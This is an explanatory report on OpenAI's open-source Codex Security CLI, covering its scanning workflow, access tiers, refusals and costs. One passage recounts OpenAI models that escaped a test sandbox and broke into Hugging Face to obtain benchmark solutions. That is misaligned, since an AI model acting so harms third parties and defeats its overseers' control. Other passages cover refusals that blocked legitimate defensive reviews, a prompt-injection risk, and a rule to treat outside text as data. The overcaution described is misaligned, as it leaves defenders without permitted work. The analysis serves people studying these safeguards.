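The `bulk-scan` command runs the same kind of scan on a list of repositories. It can find them on GitHub, where it offers the engineer those with activity in the last 90 days and leaves out archived projects and copies of other people's projects. For repeated or automatic use, the engineer supplies the list as a CSV file, a table that any spreadsheet program can open. Each row needs a name, the repository's address and a *revision*, the full code that identifies one commit. Three optional columns set the folder to scan, the mode and any extra instructions, so the shop could request a deep scan of its payment service and a standard scan of everything else.

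Because the revision is fixed, two people who use the same list scan the same code. The list goes out of date as soon as someone changes a repository, so a monthly campaign needs new revisions each month. If a campaign stops partway, running the same command again resumes it from the saved results.

By default, `bulk-scan` scans four repositories at a time and makes one attempt at each. In deep mode, with four workers in each deep scan, this means sixteen standard scans run at once. The `--workers` option sets the number of repositories scanned at once in `bulk-scan`, but in `scan` it sets the number of workers inside one deep scan.

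A bulk scan reviews each repository separately. Suppose the shop's website checks who owns an invoice before it requests the PDF from a separate billing service, which accepts any request. Each repository might look reasonable alone, and only someone who knew that outsiders could also reach the billing service would see the danger. By December, *Codex Security* recommended bulk scans for independent repositories and directed users to a different procedure for an application spread across several.

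### Following a finding from one scan to the next

The workbench stores past scans in a database on the user's machine. An engineer can list them, open an old report, or repeat a scan on the current code. To compare two scans, the program must first match findings that describe the same flaw. The `scans match` command matches them by root cause, which can take an additional call to the model. Line numbers are unreliable for this because adding a comment at the top of a file moves everything below it.

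The `scans compare` command then labels each finding as new, persisting, reopened, resolved or unknown. A finding missing from the later scan does not count as resolved if that scan was incomplete or did not cover the same code. For example, if the shop scans everything in June but only its search page in July, the invoice flaw does not count as resolved. A later scan can still read the invoice route and miss the flaw, so OpenAI provides a separate `validate` command that tests one finding against the current code. Copes recommends it for anything important.

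The same database stores the team's decisions about false positives, so those decisions are not automatically shared with the code. GitHub's standard CI machines start each job from a clean state, so a false alarm that an engineer dismissed on a laptop may return in the next pull request unless the team preserves the scan database between CI jobs. The CSV export also omits these decisions and marks every finding as open.

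Duplicates can also build up in a team's issue tracker. As of August, the CLI could turn each finding into a ticket in Linear, a service for managing software projects. It did not check for existing tickets, so publishing the same scan twice created two full sets. By December, OpenAI had added tracking in Jira and GitHub.

### What a scan can read, run and reveal

A scan runs with the permissions of the person who starts it. Under the default settings in OpenAI's August instructions, it can read any file on the computer that this person can read, and it can write to the repository and the folder that holds the scan database. If a developer keeps a backup of customer records in another folder, the scan can read those too.

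The agent can ask to go beyond these limits. An automatic reviewer, not a person, decides each request and can grant extra permissions for that operation. The tool seems to have refused all such requests by default until soon after its release. According to the instructions for version 0.1.14, from 16 August, older saved scans still refuse them when rerun. The same instructions give a setting, `approval_policy="never"`, that restores this refusal. But according to OpenAI's SDK documentation from September, a program's settings cannot change the approval policy, so engineers should test the option on their installed version before relying on it.

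Programs that the scan starts may also inherit *credentials*, the passwords and access keys stored in the developer's terminal session. For example, the session might still hold a key for the shop's cloud account that the developer used an hour earlier. Validation makes this riskier because it can involve running the repository's own code. If that code is malicious, it has access to any credentials the scan inherited.

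OpenAI advises scanning only trusted repositories and removing unrelated credentials first. For more protection, a team can use the *container* setup that OpenAI publishes for bulk scans. A container is an isolated environment where programs can access only the files and keys its owner supplies. OpenAI's version also runs them without administrator rights.

The restriction to trusted code is awkward for open-source projects, which receive pull requests from strangers. OpenAI's CI examples skip any pull request from a *fork* (an outsider's copy of the repository), because the scan job holds an API key that the outsider's code might steal. The examples therefore leave out the changes that a maintainer has most reason to check. The skill for reviewing changes tells the agent to treat outside material as data and never as instructions, in case someone has hidden a command to the model in a comment.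 But this is a written request to a language model, so it gives much weaker protection than keeping the key out of reach.

An ordinary scan sends the source code itself off the machine to a hosted model, which can analyse only what it receives. A company that has promised its customers to keep source code on its own network would break that promise by running such a scan with any supported provider.

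Scan results are sensitive as well. A good finding includes the vulnerable code, its line number and an explanation of how to exploit it, so it is as useful to an attacker as to the engineer who has to fix it. Session logs can contain source code and passwords, and the SDK does not remove them from the session events it passes to other programs. OpenAI advises keeping results in a private location, but a CI system may publish them accidentally. On a public repository, everyone can see comments on a pull request. These comments usually concern unmerged code, but the scan also reads the existing code around a change, so a comment could reveal a flaw in code already in production before anyone has fixed it.

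## What is open and what is gated

Anyone can read and change the method a scan follows, but OpenAI's models and its cloud service are gated. The Next Web's claim on 29 July 2026 that the scanner "is still locked up" was therefore only partly right, and it has become less accurate since. When the claim was published, OpenAI officially supported only its own models. By mid-August, the package's instructions explained how to run a scan on models from other companies.

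Different people control different layers of the product:

| Layer | Who may read it | Who may change it | Who may run it | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client code | Anyone | Anyone, in their own copy | Anyone | Nobody, for versions already published |
| Skills and prompts | Anyone | Anyone, in their own copy | Anyone with a model that can follow them | Nobody, for versions already published |
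| Codex Security access | Does not apply, since this is a permission | OpenAI and workspace administrators | Does not apply | OpenAI and workspace administrators |
| Model inference (the model's work during a scan) | Users see what they send and what comes back | Users choose the model and its settings | Customers of OpenAI or another supported provider | The provider |
| Weights of OpenAI's default model | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI and companies that host the model for it | OpenAI |
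| OpenAI's cloud service | Customers see findings and threat models, not the service's code | OpenAI, though customers can edit their threat models | Customers with access who connect a GitHub repository | OpenAI and workspace administrators |

The client code and the skills are open source in the usual sense, because their Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, study, change and share them. Software can be open source even if it depends on a closed service. For example, an email program can be open source even if all its users have accounts with a closed email service.

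The shop's invoice flaw shows where the boundary lies. An engineer can read and rewrite the published skill's instruction to name the nearest safeguard and explain why it fails. The conclusion that `requireLogin` identifies the customer but doesn't protect the invoice comes from the model. If the model misses the flaw, the engineer can check whether the instructions were at fault, but cannot inspect the model to see what went wrong.

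### What counts as the scanner

The Next Web described the release as an open wrapper with a "gated engine" inside, citing RuntimeWire, another news outlet, for the limited access. On 31 July, the Russian news site SecurityLab likewise wrote that OpenAI had opened the shell and the development kit but kept control of access to the scanner underneath. Mitch Ashley, the Futurum Group analyst, called the release "distribution, not openness" because OpenAI "open-sourced the client and kept the scanner."

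Trilogy AI read the source code and drew the boundary between open and gated differently. The Codex Security CLI does more than a typical wrapper, which sends its input to a tool elsewhere and prints the answer. It contains the plugin's scan workflow and runs it from the user's machine, with only the model remote. Users can therefore open the files that contain the validation criteria and the rules for rating severity.

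Trilogy AI's reading of the code is better evidence here than the news reports, because the dispute is about what the package contains and Trilogy AI inspected it. Ashley said that OpenAI's backend holds "the model, triage logic, and the billing relationship". He was right about the default model, and about billing for anyone who scans through an OpenAI account. But Trilogy AI found that the published skills contain much of the triage logic for a local scan, meaning the steps that decide which suspicions become findings and how serious they are. Ashley also contrasts distribution and openness too sharply, since a company can release truly open software because it expects the software to bring in customers.

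The headline of Sébastien's article contradicts The Next Web's, *OpenAI Open-Sourced Its Security Scanner*, but the two articles report nearly the same facts. Sébastien's says that the client and thirteen skills are open, and that someone without access to the service can read the prompts but cannot run a scan. Much of the disagreement is over the word "scanner". Neither writer would have much reason to object to the sentence "OpenAI published the scan workflow and kept the model".

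They could still disagree about how much of the tool's value lies in each part. OpenAI gave away little if a strong model finds most of the same flaws when just asked to look for them, but a good deal, including to competitors, if the skills make a large difference. An experiment could measure the effects of the model and the skills separately by scanning the same code with different models using the same skills, and then with the same model using simpler instructions. Promptfoo's *OpenAI Codex Security SDK* documents an integration that could run such a test, with settings for the model, the model provider and a replacement plugin.

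### Who could run a scan, from July to December

At release, OpenAI described the CLI and SDK as a limited beta for approved customers and partners. But Trilogy AI noted that OpenAI's help centre was at the same time offering Codex Security as a research preview to ChatGPT Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu users. An individual can buy a Pro plan without approval.

Early users' experience fits the looser description, at least for Pro subscribers. One Hacker News reader on a Pro plan scanned a small repository for almost an hour, and the run failed only because the repository changed during the scan. Michael D'Angelo of OpenAI replied with an apology for the failure and did not ask whether the reader had approval. He also told open-source maintainers that they could apply for conditional access. These few comments from one thread cannot show how OpenAI treated every type of account.

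The phrase "approved customers" probably conflated Codex Security access, which belongs to an account or workspace, with Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's separate vetting programme for people who do security work. According to Trilogy AI, OpenAI's quickstart warned in July that some full-repository scans might require Trusted Access, depending on the account and the repository. The August instructions on Socket limit the requirement to "some cybersecurity requests and protected findings". The July wording could reasonably be read to mean that OpenAI had to vet a company before the company could scan its own code, but the August wording suggests that an ordinary scan can at least begin without vetting.

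In November, OpenAI's help page, *Codex Security*, still called the product a research preview and listed the same four eligible plans.

Customers also control some of the access. According to the help page, an administrator of an Enterprise or Edu workspace can switch Codex Security on or off and limit it to certain roles or groups. If the shop had such a workspace, it could give its security engineers access and exclude temporary staff without involving OpenAI. However, the switch is in the Codex Cloud settings, and the page describes scans of connected GitHub repositories. It does not specify whether turning the switch off also stops a member from running the CLI on a laptop.

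By early December, the project's README, *Codex Security*, listed a few steps for new users: install Node.js and Python, install the package, sign in and scan. It mentions Trusted Access for some requests but includes no step for requesting Codex Security access. By then, OpenAI was also promoting the tool to developers generally. *Building security review into your SDLC with Codex Security*, a post on its developer blog online by late November, offers four principles for adding security reviews to the software development life cycle (SDLC) with Codex Security and the CLI.

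The cloud service remained a separate product. Daws (2026) reported on 30 September, in *OpenAI Codex Security Cloud reviews new GitHub commits*, that OpenAI had expanded it to watch GitHub repositories continuously, review new commits and prepare fixes. OpenAI charges by the token. Existing customers have to opt in before paid use begins, and scanning pauses if their funding runs out. The service includes approved access called Daybreak Blue, but according to the help page, this access does not carry over to other Codex Security products or to the API, so a customer may not have the same permissions in the terminal as in the cloud.

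According to the README, the cloud connection is optional and local scans work without it. A team that lost the cloud service would lose continuous monitoring but could still start scans from its own machines or CI system.

### Running the workflow on another company's model

During the July discussion, D'Angelo wrote that OpenAI was working on official support for other models and that, because the code was open, it was already "pretty easy" to have a coding agent switch the model. Official support followed within three weeks. The instructions for version 0.1.14, dated 16 August, cover OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many companies. The user supplies an OpenRouter key, then names the service with `--provider` and the model with `--model` in the scan command. The example selects Claude Sonnet 4.5, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. OpenAI used the same model as an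 example in its SDK documentation in September. The August instructions also cover Fireworks AI, which hosts models for other businesses, and Amazon's equivalent, Bedrock. The Fireworks example uses a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the Bedrock example uses one of OpenAI's own.

This weakens The Next Web's claim even if "scanner" means the workflow and the model together. A team can run OpenAI's published workflow with Anthropic's model, in which case OpenAI does none of the inference. The scan still depends on a company that can refuse service, raise prices or retire the model, but the team can choose the company.

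A scan can run on another model, but the results may not be as good. The Promptfoo team refined the skills through heavy testing, presumably on OpenAI's models, and instructions that suit one model may work less well on another. The example commands show that other models can be connected, but they come with no comparison of how many flaws each model finds. OpenAI still uses its own model by default.

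Using Bedrock changes less than using OpenRouter if the team keeps using an OpenAI model. Amazon then manages access, quotas and billing, but the model is still OpenAI's. Bedrock also cannot replace OpenAI's cloud service. OpenAI's *Use Codex with Amazon Bedrock* lists local Codex workflows as supported and cloud agents, including the security agent, as unavailable.

### Does every scan still need Codex Security access?

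OpenAI's September SDK documentation lists Codex Security access as a requirement for running scans, but later appears to contradict this by explaining how to run them on a Claude model with an OpenRouter key. Copes repeated the requirement in a guide that was online in November. OpenAI could be enforcing the requirement in software or by contract, or the sentence in its documentation could be left over from July.

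OpenAI can enforce access restrictions when someone signs in with ChatGPT or an OpenAI API key, because its servers can identify the account behind each request and refuse it. According to the README, Bedrock users need AWS credentials but no separate OpenAI login, so a scan can run without identifying an OpenAI account whose permissions the company could check. OpenAI could build a check into the client, but the code is public and the licence allows anyone to remove the check.

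OpenAI might make access a condition in the terms its own customers accept, even without enforcing it. But the Apache licence contains no such condition, and a company that rents a model from Amazon may have no agreement with OpenAI beyond that licence. Neither the SDK documentation nor the README points to a term that would cover this case.

The remaining explanation is that the wording is outdated. In July every officially supported scan went through OpenAI, so a general statement that scans require Codex Security access was accurate. OpenAI then added other providers and may not have revised the sentence. But the requirement has not lapsed entirely. Promptfoo's November documentation, which covered package versions up to 0.8, made access depend on "the authenticated account and organization". Promptfoo also advised users whose scans fail at sign-in to check that their account has the necessary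 Codex Security permissions. That advice applies to people who sign in with ChatGPT or an OpenAI key, since those are the logins described for its integration.

OpenAI probably requires Codex Security access only for scans through its own accounts and never narrowed the sentence after adding other providers, but the public documentation does not confirm this. An engineer could test for a technical barrier by running a scan with only AWS credentials on a machine that has never held an OpenAI login. A successful scan would rule out a technical barrier on that route, but only OpenAI can clarify whether it also intends a contractual restriction. A company that plans to depend on another provider should get that answer in writing.

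### If OpenAI ends a team's access

If OpenAI closed the shop's account, the shop could still use, change and share its copy of version 0.1.14, because the Apache 2.0 licence is perpetual and irrevocable for anyone who follows its terms. The shop would keep these rights even if OpenAI deleted the public repository or released the next version under a stricter licence. The licence also grants permission under any patents that the contributors' code would otherwise infringe, but the shop would lose that permission if it sued anyone, claiming that the software infringes a patent.

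The licence comes with no warranty and no promise of updates. If a new release of Python breaks a helper script, the shop has to repair the script. The licence also grants no right to OpenAI's trademarks, so the shop would need a different name for any altered version it published.

The shop would keep the code, along with the reports, findings and scan history on its own machines and the reasons its engineers gave for dismissing false alarms. It could still open old reports and export them to other tools, because neither task needs a model. New scans through OpenAI would stop, and so would the commands that validate a finding or write a patch, which both need a model.

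To start scanning again, the shop could sign up with another supported provider and change two settings. It would then have to check the new model's results before trusting them, because a different model might miss a flaw similar to the invoice one, even with every skill unchanged. Trilogy AI warned in July that a team could keep the workflow code and still lose the ability to run scans. That risk is smaller now, because losing access to OpenAI no longer means losing every supported model.

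The same problem can arise without any dispute when a provider retires the hosted model named in a team's settings. Even if the team has kept its copy of the client unchanged for years, the client stops working until someone picks a replacement model.

### Open code and open weights

A model's *weights* are the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds to any input. If a developer publishes them, anyone with powerful enough computers can run the model without sending data to the developer or asking permission. OpenAI's client code doesn't let a team run the model this way.

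Trilogy AI makes this contrast with its own security guide, which uses an *open-weight* model, one with downloadable weights, as its reference. If the license is permissive enough, a team can move the model between hosting companies or run it on its own servers, which it needs to do if its source code must stay on its own network. Open client code lets a team inspect and rewrite the procedure, so a team needs that code to audit how a scanner reaches its verdicts.

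Published weights can also carry restrictions. In the Hacker News thread that Michael joined, a reader quoted the licence of Kimi K3, the model Trilogy AI's guide uses. It requires a business that sells access to models to make a separate agreement with the developer, Moonshot AI, before any commercial use if the business and its affiliates have combined revenue of more than $20 million over twelve months. That would not affect the online shop directly, but it could limit how many hosting companies offer the model and how hard they compete on price. OpenAI's client code has no comparable revenue limit.

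The two kinds of openness can work together. Alibaba publishes the weights of the Qwen model in OpenAI's Fireworks example, so a team could start with the model hosted on Fireworks and later move it to its own hardware. OpenAI's list of supported providers does not include a private server. However, the SDK's settings for OpenRouter are mainly a web address, the name of the variable that holds the key, and the protocol, so an engineer could probably adapt them to a machine inside the company. If the client rejected that address, the licence would allow the engineer to change the client.

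## Refusals during scans and the vetting of defenders

A scan can stop before it finishes even if the customer has Codex Security access and a supported model. The model may refuse part of the work, or a filter around it may block the request, because a search for security flaws looks much the same whether a defender or an attacker runs it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which announced the company's vetting programme on 5 February, gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that could come from someone who wants to fix a program or break into it.

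Security work of this kind is *dual-use*, meaning the same knowledge can be used for both defence and attack. The shop's engineers need the test in which Ana downloads Ben's invoice, to confirm the flaw and to check the repair. A thief could use the same steps on the live shop.

Having the code does not prove that someone owns it, either. Someone could download an open-source project, or get a stolen copy of the shop's repository, and call it "my code". The model can't reliably check who sent the files and the request. It would be useless for security work if it refused every such request, but answering them all would help attackers too. As a compromise, OpenAI allows ordinary defensive work by default and asks for proof of identity and purpose before relaxing the limits on riskier work.

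### Permission, safeguards and vetting

Codex Security access lets someone use the product but does not change which requests the model refuses. Trilogy AI made this point in July, warning that a successful sign-in does not guarantee every scan capability.

The model's response depends on safeguards at two levels. OpenAI trains its models to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, so the model may reply but decline to help. Separately, automated classifiers check traffic for signs of suspicious activity. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting page, these system-level filters can block a request, slow it down or send it to a different model before the answer is complete. Loosening the filters doesn't change the model's training, so the model can still refuse a request that the filters allow.

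OpenAI may also temporarily cut off access to a model when suspicious activity passes a threshold, according to its *Cybersecurity checks*. That document covers the API, and Codex has different safeguards. Customers have to contact support to regain access before seven days have passed. If a business has not given each of its users a separate identifier, the whole organisation can lose access. A company that ran its customer-service assistant and its security work through the same API organisation could therefore lose both. OpenAI acknowledges that it is still calibrating these systems and that they may occasionally flag legitimate work.

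Users who pass the vetting for Trusted Access for Cyber get fewer refusals when doing authorised security work. OpenAI started the programme as a pilot in February and now runs it under the Daybreak name, with two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

### What early users ran into

In July, a Hacker News reader tried the Codex Security CLI on a small open-source library. The scan stopped after 41 minutes with a message that the content had been flagged for possible cybersecurity risk and a suggestion to rephrase the request or join Trusted Access. But the reader had typed only `codex-security scan .`, and the package had written the prompt, so there was little to rephrase. OpenAI also tells users, in its general guidance on safety blocks, that rewording a request does not change whether it is allowed.

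A second reader said their scan failed the same way after more than 35 minutes, and argued that OpenAI should ask about approval before a new user signs in. The complaint was fair, because both readers learned of the programme only after the scan had used up time and part of their usage allowance. By December, the project's README at least mentioned Trusted Access. Two comments are too few to show how often scans failed this way, and neither commenter identified the step that triggered the filter. Validation is a plausible candidate, because the model has to demonstrate that an attack works.

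Another reader found that in the Codex app, GPT-5.6 Sol, also the CLI's default model, sometimes reported finding a vulnerability but did not describe it. This may be worse for defenders than a stopped scan, because they know the code is unsafe but not what to fix.

Michael D'Angelo of OpenAI called this "a real limitation" and confirmed that switching from the app to the CLI would not remove it. He wrote that Trusted Access could reduce refusals, depending on the model and on which account or organisation held the approval, but that it was not "a blanket bypass". He asked the reader to send an example.

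D'Angelo also pointed open-source maintainers to an application form for Codex for Open Source, which offers conditional access to Codex Security. A commenter who identified as the lead maintainer of the text editor Vim replied that two applications had gone unanswered. This is one person's experience, but a scheme meant for maintainers should at least send a refusal to the maintainer of a project as well known as Vim. An acceptance might not have prevented safety flags anyway, because the form only offers permission to use the product, and D'Angelo directed people who wanted fewer refusals to Trusted Access.

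OpenAI's later changes address interruptions more directly than refusals. *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak* describes a plugin that shows the current phase, the files reviewed and the time elapsed, and can resume an interrupted deep scan without repeating finished work. A progress display would have helped the first reader, who assumed during the 41 minutes of silence that the program was frozen. OpenAI does not promise in the post that a scan can resume after a safety filter stops it.

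OpenAI's current Daybreak help page lists threat modelling, secure code reviews and patching under standard use, which requires no vetting. An ordinary scan of the shop's repository consists largely of these tasks. However, the page also lists secure code review among the uses of Daybreak Blue, so a company without approval cannot be sure that the filters will let every scan finish.

### How OpenAI vets defenders

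Individual applicants for Daybreak Blue must be at least 18 and have an eligible paid plan. According to OpenAI's November instructions, they first turn on Advanced Account Security, which disables passwords and emailed sign-in codes, and register a physical security key, a small device they need to sign in. They then complete an identity check. Existing members had until 1 October 2026 to meet the same account-security requirements. OpenAI presumably requires the key because an account with fewer refusals would be valuable to steal.

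Organisations apply separately, and an administrator must approve and submit the application. OpenAI may ask about the organisation's security capabilities, the work it wants to do and the workspace it plans to use. One approval covers the API and ChatGPT with Codex, but an owner must then enable access for particular people or projects.

Neither completing the steps nor buying a contract guarantees approval. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. The last criterion seems likely to favour established security teams over, say, the sole maintainer of a small library. Someone who fails verification may get another attempt, but OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn the decision or explain the checks. The programme is unavailable in some regions.

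OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification system and removed Daybreak Blue from the individual accounts affected. It apologised and told those users to apply again under the current rules, but did not guarantee that they would get their access back.

Approval applies only to a particular person or service, workspace or API project, model and product. If one of the shop's engineers has Daybreak Blue on a personal account, but the CI system scans pull requests with the company's API key, the engineer's approval does not cover those scans. Even in the right account, requests get the standard safeguards until someone turns on reduced refusals.

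Members may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not pass their access on to customers. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a separate route for security firms that want to use the models in client work. Approved partners, such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike, use the models on a client's behalf under safeguards that can include an agreed scope, logging and human oversight. The client gets the partner's findings and fixes, but no direct access to the model.

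### What Daybreak Blue and Red allow

OpenAI recommends Blue for most security teams. It reduces refusals on some general-purpose models, while Red adds models that OpenAI has trained specifically for security work. These were the rules at the end of November 2026:

| | Standard use | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended work | Threat modelling, code review, patching | Sorting vulnerabilities, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Penetration testing, exploit development, controlled vulnerability research |
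| Who can apply | No application needed | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
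| Specialised Cyber models | No access | No access | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with further approval |

(Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw.)

Blue members therefore have to choose between the newest models and fewer refusals. A team that scans with GPT-5.6 Sol can benefit from Blue, but if it moves to GPT-6.2 Sol for better results, the standard safeguards apply again. OpenAI said in November that it was working to extend reduced refusals on Astra to Blue customers. So far it has done this only for people whose organisation also holds Red.

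Blue also barely increases the share of the most dangerous requests that the model completes. When OpenAI introduced the two tiers on 10 August, it published results from an internal test of requests about advanced attacks, such as chaining several exploits or getting past a login. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them under standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6 Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%, up from 57.3% for the previous Cyber model.

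The small gain from Blue reflects the two levels of safeguards. OpenAI wrote that Blue lifted the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model's training still led it to refuse almost everything in this test. The test does not measure how often either version refuses an ordinary code review, so the 2.0% is weak evidence about a scan of the shop. OpenAI has not published a comparable figure for Codex Security scans, which would be more useful to a prospective customer.

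Since August, OpenAI has been more careful in what it says approval achieves. It now warns in its help pages that system-level blocks and model refusals can both persist, even with Red. A member who hits an unexpected block on clearly defensive work can report the exact message and model name to support.

### The case for restriction

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies have published accounts of the breach. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reports that an autonomous AI system had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. It did not yet know which model was responsible.

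OpenAI (2026) reported on 21 July that its own models had broken into Hugging Face while it was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. To measure the most they could do, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and left out the classifiers it uses with customers. The models escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw in other software, then attacked Hugging Face to get the solutions to the test. OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, attributes the attack mainly to the unreleased model.

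The basic facts are well supported because the victim described the intrusion before anyone knew who was responsible, and OpenAI then accepted responsibility even though the incident embarrassed it. OpenAI also reported that its models had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on other services during the incident.

The break-in is strong evidence that models with reduced safeguards can attack real, well-defended systems. Axios drew the same conclusion in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A company that offered this ability to anonymous customers would be relying on their good intentions. OpenAI has since classed GPT-6 Cyber as "Critical" for cybersecurity risk under its safety framework, a level above the "High" it gave GPT-5.6 Cyber.

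The incident supports vetting less directly. Vetting is meant to keep out people with bad intentions, but OpenAI's researchers did not intend to attack Hugging Face and would presumably have passed any identity check. The models went beyond their task. Isolation, monitoring and limits on what an agent may do address that risk better, and OpenAI recommends all three to Daybreak members. The test had also prompted the models to pursue advanced exploitation, which is very different from asking whether an invoice page checks that the user owns the invoice. The case for restriction is therefore much stronger for exploit development than for code review.

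### The case against, from the same incident

While responding to the attack, Hugging Face's security team wanted to use AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 recorded events, which meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands. The commercial models it tried first blocked the requests because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines, which kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in-house. The analysis took hours, and the team estimated that it would normally have taken days.

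Hugging Face did not name the companies whose models had blocked it. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) refers only to a leading American AI company, so the failure cannot be attributed to OpenAI specifically.

The attacking models had reduced refusals while the defenders' models had full ones, the reverse of what safeguards are supposed to achieve. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, responded by calling for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". But his company also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised having a capable model tested and ready on one's own hardware before an emergency.

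OpenAI added Hugging Face to Trusted Access after the break-in. Incident response is now one of the listed uses of Daybreak Blue, so an approved team might fare better in a similar break-in. But applications take time to review and can be rejected, so applying is of little use to a company that already has an intruder in its network.

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and co-founder of the education company Coursera, described in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (2026) how his team sought a security review of OpenWorker, its open-source AI agent. The team tried Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Claude Fable 5, but neither would do the full review. Codex competently mapped out possible lines of attack, then declined to go further. The team completed the review with two open-weight models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, running in OpenWorker itself.

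Ng wrote that he could see no security benefit in refusing to help a team find flaws in its own code. He is right when the team's ownership is certain. But OpenWorker's code is public, so OpenAI could have received the same files and the same request from an attacker. An attacker could also use the open-weight models that Ng's team used, so a refusal protects the public only to the extent that OpenAI's hosted model can find or exploit flaws that freely available models cannot.

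OpenAI made a related argument in February, when it predicted that many providers would soon offer capable models, some with open weights, and concluded that defenders should get its best tools first. By that reasoning, blocking a code review has little benefit to offset the harm, while limits on building working exploits may still give defenders more time.

Ng's account is limited evidence. He was promoting OpenWorker and open models in the same letter, and he said the review gave his team confidence but did not list its findings. His team used Codex as a general coding agent, not the Codex Security CLI, and he did not say whether the team had Trusted Access. But he also said several security officers had told him of the same frustration, and his description of Codex resembles what the Hacker News readers saw.

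### Anthropic's safeguards on the same request

Ng's test is useful for comparing the two companies because his team gave both agents the same project. Fable 5's safeguards flagged the request for a security scan. Codex stopped partway, and the other agent, apparently Claude Code, proposed continuing with a less capable model.

The difference may not hold generally, because OpenAI's filters can also send a request to a fallback model. Users had complained about both companies before Ng did. One reader in the July thread had planned to leave Anthropic for OpenAI because of Anthropic's safety restrictions, and was disappointed to find "more of the same".

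A scan that falls back to a weaker model can produce a normal-looking report while missing flaws that the stronger model would have found. If the scan had stopped instead, it would be obviously unfinished. An engineer who accepts the fallback should record which model did the work and should not treat a clean result as equivalent to one from the original model.

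## What scans cost and how early runs failed

The Codex Security CLI is free, but every scan uses a hosted model, and the provider charges for it even if the scan doesn't finish. OpenAI prices three kinds of token separately. *Input* tokens are the text the model reads, and *output* tokens are the text it writes, including its reasoning. OpenAI charges much less for *cached input*, which is text the model processed in a recent request and can reuse.

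Most of a scan's tokens are cached input because the model keeps no memory between requests. Each time an agent opens a file or runs a test, the client resends the conversation with the new result added. The 31 July post *Codex Security CLI Goes Open Source* reports second-hand that one scan used about 6.7 million cached tokens, 331,000 new input tokens and 35,000 output tokens, and cost $6.04. That cost matches OpenAI's prices for its default model that month.

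### What drives the bill

Repository size is a poor guide to cost, although a larger repository gives the agents more to read. According to the same post, again second-hand, scans of a nine-file repository cost between $1.46 and $8.54 and took three to ten minutes. The cost depends heavily on how many suspected vulnerabilities the model investigates and how hard each one is to test. The shop's invoice route has three lines of code, but checking it means finding out who is allowed to see an invoice, then building a test with two customers.

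The model determines the price per token, and the reasoning effort affects how many tokens it uses. According to OpenAI's rate card for Enterprise customers, higher effort can raise the total cost but doesn't change the price per token. At release, the CLI defaulted to GPT-5.6 Sol at extra-high effort, the second-highest of six settings, and OpenAI's SDK documentation still listed those defaults in September. The December README does not name a default model, and OpenAI's general Codex CLI has since moved to GPT-6.2 Sol, so the Security CLI may have changed too. The command `codex-security info --json` prints the model and effort that an installed version uses.

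Delegating work to subagents also adds to the cost. Forrester's *OpenAI’s Daybreak Promises To Improve AppSec But Introduces A New Pricing Model* quotes a warning in OpenAI's documentation that this uses more tokens than a comparable run by one agent. Each subagent has to read the relevant code itself, and a scan can have eight subagents at once. Engineers can lower that number, but the scan will take longer.

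A deep scan repeats the standard scan to catch flaws that a single run might miss. Under the default settings, it takes at least four runs and can take forty. Validating a finding or writing a patch afterwards starts new work at the same default effort, and matching findings with earlier scans can add a request even when the scan has a cost limit.

### Subscription allowances and API billing

When a developer signs in with a ChatGPT subscription such as Pro, scans count against the plan's five-hour and weekly usage limits. They add nothing to the monthly fee, but they can use up the allowance the developer needs for ordinary coding. If the developer uses an API key instead, OpenAI charges for every token. Some Enterprise customers who sign in with ChatGPT also pay by the token, under a separate type of contract.

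A developer with a ChatGPT subscription can accidentally have a scan billed to an API key instead. According to the August instructions on Socket, an API key in the terminal session takes precedence over a stored ChatGPT login. An interactive scan prompts the developer to choose between them, but a scan in CI uses the key without a prompt. The option `--auth chatgpt` makes the scan use the subscription.

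When OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol in August, API customers paid less per scan, but the allowances in subscription plans stayed the same. OpenAI also charges API customers extra for requests to GPT-5.6 models above 272,000 input tokens, but does not apply that surcharge to people who use Codex through a ChatGPT login.

### A worked estimate

Suppose a standard scan of the shop's whole repository uses 500,000 new input tokens, 8 million cached tokens and 100,000 output tokens. These counts are invented, but the prices are real. In late November, OpenAI charged API customers $2.00 per million input tokens for GPT-6.2 Sol, $0.10 per million cached tokens and $10.00 per million output tokens. The scan would cost:

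(0.5 × $2.00) + (8 × $0.10) + (0.1 × $10.00) = $2.80

The same token counts give very different bills with other models:

| Model | New input | Cached input | Output | Total |
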